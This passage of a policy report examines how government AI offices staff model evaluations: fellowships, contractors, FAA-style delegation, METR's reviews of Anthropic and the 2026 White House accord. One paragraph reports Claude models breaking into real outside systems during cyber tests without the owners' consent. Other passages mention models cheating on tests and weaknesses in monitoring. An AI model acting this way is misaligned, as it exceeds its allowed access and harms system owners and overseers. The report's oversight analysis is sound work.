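| One year | 39% | 4.7 |
| Two years | 66% | 7.9 |
| Six years | 88% | 10.5 |

With two-year terms, the office has 12 posts but gets the work of about eight experienced people. If it always had a successor ready on the day someone left, the figure would rise to nine. The example understates what newcomers contribute, since they do some useful work in their first six months, but it also leaves out the time their colleagues spend training them.

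It also assumes that experience stays useful, but someone who left a frontier company last month may know methods that a six-year government veteran has never used. Liu's finding that rulemakers with outside experience finished more of their proposals is consistent with this, though it concerns regulations, not tests. An office probably needs a core of permanent staff who remember past evaluations and a smaller group of temporary staff who know how companies are building the newest models.

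Some fellows stay on after their fellowships end. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and became one of the senator's long-serving technology advisers. His case shows that a one-year fellowship can lead to lasting expertise when the office has a permanent job to offer and the fellow wants it, but a single well-known success is weak evidence of how often this happens.

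The first Tech Force recruits will finish their two years between about May and November 2028, just before or around the next presidential election. Agencies could lose many of them shortly before a new administration replaces the agencies' political leaders. A House bill from November 2026 would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). If it passed, an office could treat a fellowship as a long trial for both sides, but it would still need money for a permanent post afterward.

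Evidence on results is poor because agencies have seldom looked for it. GAO found that 22 of 23 large agencies used special initiatives to recruit, train or retain cyber staff, but had not evaluated how well most of these initiatives worked. Nine agencies had looked at some aspects of costs, benefits or performance. Without better records, agencies can't tell whether fellows do better work than ordinary recruits or only have better credentials.

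OPM could use Tech Force to find out by comparing its recruits with permanent engineers of similar age and experience who joined the same agencies in 2026. After three years, it could check how many in each group remained, how long their projects took and how their managers rated the work. The groups would not match perfectly, because people who choose a two-year job may differ from those who want a career, but agencies would still learn much more from this comparison than from a count of new hires.

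The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, may not be ready to make such a comparison. In a separate review, GAO checked five departments against 15 recommended practices for planning their cyber workforce. Commerce fully met three, partly met three and did not meet nine. Homeland Security fully met 14, yet it still hired far fewer people through its own talent system than it had planned. GAO found that none of the five had evaluated whether its efforts to solve its recruitment and retention problems were working.

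## Relying on contractors, outside evaluators and the companies themselves

An office that can't recruit enough engineers can pay outside ones or let AI companies arrange the checking. Either approach can produce results within weeks, but the office still has to decide what to ask for and whether to trust the results, which takes the same kind of experts it failed to hire, though fewer of them. The longest experience with such arrangements comes from contractors who help agencies write rules and from aircraft makers that approve their own designs.

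### How much judgement leaves the office

An office gives up the least control when it buys tools, such as software that runs tests or sorts transcripts. Its staff still choose the questions and interpret the results, although the supplier has already made some choices, such as what counts as a refusal.

Contract staff work on tasks that officials set, much as fellows and guest researchers do, but their employer wants the agency to renew its contract. When an office commissions a whole evaluation, the office sets the main question and the contractor chooses most of the methods. If a company arranges an independent review, the government relies on a reviewer it didn't choose, who saw only what the company agreed to show. If the company does its own testing, the government relies entirely on what the company reports.

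| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Who sees the data | Who pays | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought tools | The office | The office | The office | The office |
| Contract staff | The office | The office and the contractor | The office | The office; the contractor only under its contract |
| Commissioned evaluation | The office in outline, the contractor in detail | The contractor, and the office as far as the contract provides | The office | The contractor for the test, the office for acting on it |
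| Review arranged by the company | The company and the reviewer, by negotiation | The reviewer, as far as the company allows | The company or the reviewer's donors | The reviewer for its conclusions, the company for any harm |
| Self-testing | The company | The company | The company | The company, if anyone outside finds the error |

Responsibility for an outside evaluation can be hard to assign. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, without the owners' consent. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the internet. Anthropic was running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. An office that commissions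 similar work should decide beforehand who will monitor the internet connection and who will notify the owners of any affected systems.

### What a buyer has to know

Suppose an office asks a contractor whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, and the model fails all 20 of the contractor's tests. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so the result can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. An attacker with such a model would have about a 78% chance of getting in within ten attempts. Lowering the upper limit on the plausible success rate to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. The office needs someone who knows enough to require that many attempts in the contract.

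The contract also has to specify which version of the model the contractor tests, how hard the testers must try to draw out its abilities, and whether the office gets the transcripts or only a summary. With only a summary, the office can't check whether the model cheated or whether a broken tool lowered its score.

Outsourcing can still help a small team evaluate more models. In the earlier example of an office with 12 reviewers, contractors could take over building tests, running them and reading transcripts. If supervising them took three person-weeks per model, the office could evaluate twice as many models, the same gain as from AI tools. But if the few reviewers able to supervise the contractors left, a bigger contracting budget wouldn't help much.

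### Decisions only officials may make

American agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" work, which a 1998 law defines as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. Federal procurement rules bar agencies from paying contractors to decide agency policy, determine the content of regulations, approve licences or control prosecutions. Agencies must also take extra care when they contract out work that comes close to this category, such as helping to develop regulations.

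An AI office can still hire contractors for plenty of work. BIS could hire one to measure how a chip's performance affects model training, but an official would have to choose the threshold above which exporters need a licence. Much of CAISI's testing seems to fall outside the ban because CAISI issues no orders.

The ban covers only who makes the decision, so an official can comply by signing whatever the contractor recommends. An official with no technical colleagues may have little choice but to do so.

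### Contractors who help write rules

Bridget Dooling and Rachel Augustine Potter studied how agencies use contractors in rulemaking by surveying agencies' rulemaking contacts and interviewing 45 officials, contractors and experts, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*. They found that contractors helped with nearly every task involved in writing a rule, including reviewing public comments.

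Agencies don't routinely name the contractors who work on their rules, so it is hard to say what share of rules involve them. For federal contracting as a whole, Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors* puts spending on service contracts at about $400 billion in fiscal year 2020 and cites an estimate of roughly three contract employees for every civil servant.

Dooling and Potter accept in *Regulatory Body Shops* that some agencies turn to contractors because they don't have the staff to write their rules. An agency with an urgent rule and no economist may be unable to issue the rule without a contractor's economist. Hiring a contractor also makes sense when an agency needs a skill only once.

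Some argue that current law doesn't deal adequately with contractors' conflicts of interest. The criminal statute that keeps officials off matters affecting their own finances generally doesn't cover a contractor's employees, and a consulting firm may also work for the industry that its government client regulates. Relying on contractors can also weaken an agency's reasoning. Over the long run, heavy use of them may erode the agency's ability to write rules, presumably because officials who only manage contracts get little practice at it.

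Dooling and Potter also see a legal risk under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make rules. They warned that an agency could weaken its claim to Chevron deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the warning is out of date. But agencies now have to win more arguments on the strength of their own reasoning, which makes concerns about the quality of that reasoning more important.

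A survey and interviews can show what contractors do, but not whether the rules they worked on were worse than others or lost more often in court. Better disclosure would make that comparison possible. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned the original study. ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* recommends that agencies generally disclose a contractor's identity and role when its work on a rule comes close to being an inherently governmental function. Readers of a frontier AI rule could then check whether the contractor had worked for a developer.

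### Aircraft makers that approve their own designs

Congress has gone further in aviation, where it has long let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise private individuals to examine and approve aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. The ban on contracting out governmental work doesn't prevent this, because a statute specifically allows it and the manufacturer isn't working under a government contract. Since 2009 large manufacturers have run units of their own employees to do this work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

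Manufacturers' engineers know their designs better than anyone else, and American airliners had an excellent safety record under this system. The system also saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds, but some FAA specialists who needed to know didn't get a full account of the change. The FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

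An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel recommended checking whether the FAA's Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

More experts at the FAA might not have been enough. A House committee's 2020 inquiry described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. That December, Congress kept the system of delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened it, partly by making the FAA approve the individual members of the manufacturers' units that do this work.

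Delegation would be riskier in AI. The FAA can take a task back from Boeing, but CAISI has no such power over AI developers. The FAA and Boeing also work from detailed standards built up over decades, while the tests CAISI uses may be a few months old. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had formed its first impression of it, and AI developers change their models far more often than aircraft makers change their designs.

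### Outside testers on government work

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six parts. Five covered specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the sixth covered software for evaluating agents. IFP estimated that a technical employee in the United States costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, the money would pay for roughly 30 person-years of work. The office can use its legal powers to demand access to a model, so its contractors don't have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

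UK AISI has used outside help from the start. In 2023 its predecessor, a government taskforce, worked with ARC Evals, which became the independent non-profit METR that December. In 2025 UK AISI supported a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 AI agents. No government office could employ as many attackers as the competition drew, but someone still had to define what counted as a successful attack.

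CAISI gets much of its outside expertise from other federal agencies, which keeps the judgement inside government. CAISI's consortium of outside organisations includes METR. METR also lists partnerships with UK AISI and several AI companies, and it provides technical assistance to the AI Office. Sharing an evaluator saves effort, but a mistake in METR's methods could mislead several governments at once.

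METR can also raise money faster than some of the public bodies it helps. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. That is about seven times CAISI's allocation for a year, although the commitments may cover several years.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR then reviewed two parts of it under very different terms.

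The October review covered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

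Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. That counts in its favour, but the public sees only the published reviews, so it can't tell how often companies with a veto use it.

The November assessment was much more thorough. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so it put in around 28 person-weeks, slightly more than the full evaluation in the earlier example. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

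METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. Scores on Anthropic's benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

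Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more candid than redacting silently. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them.

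The access still gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's published report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

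Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Outside reviews can also change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes to the report. In a separate search for break-ins during cyber tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

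A few skilled people can do a lot with good access. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, later did much the same at OpenAI. With similar access, CAISI might do useful work of this kind even at its present size.

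How much the public learns seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle when the evidence would help a competitor build better models.

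### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

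The companies agreed on deadlines in early December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

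Government has a very small part in this. Each company writes its own controls and hires its own auditor, and ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show how much the terms matter. It signed them on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can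 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The four assessors also differ in independence. METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within access limits the two have agreed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the deal falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

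### Private verifiers under public supervision

Ball proposes giving government a larger role than it has under the accord, without making it run every test. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort lawsuits for harm caused by customers' misuse of their models.

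Relying on private bodies could suit a government that is short of specialists, since these bodies can pay more and hire faster. Competing bodies could also try different methods. Ball adds that such a body could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, and good evidence from pollution control shows that they can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to run an experiment on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more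 for accuracy. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

An AI office could copy all of this if the law allowed it, and the repeat checks wouldn't need many people. Suppose private verifiers evaluate 30 models a year and the office repeats one evaluation in ten, at 24 person-weeks each. That would take 72 person-weeks a year, or fewer than two people working full time. If a verifier wrongly cleared five models, there would be about a 41% chance that the office rechecked at least one of them. But the office's evaluators would have to be at least as skilled as the verifier's. Their results would also be less conclusive than in Gujarat, where inspectors could repeat a physical measurement, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about what an AI model can do.

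If a verifier certifies a careless developer, the proposed legal protection may prevent people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model from suing the developer. That would remove one of the developer's reasons to be careful.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower test, that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic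 in December 2025. Accenture is far too big to depend on that business, but it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Stricter rules on ties to developers would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, since many have worked for a developer or know people who do. The EU's voluntary code of practice generally requires outside evaluations of the riskiest models, but it exempts a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators that hold several companies' secrets also become attractive targets for hackers. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

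Dependence on the company for access is probably the most serious weakness. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. A legal right of access like the AI Office's would stop a company from shutting evaluators out after a bad report. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice omissions in what the company handed over.
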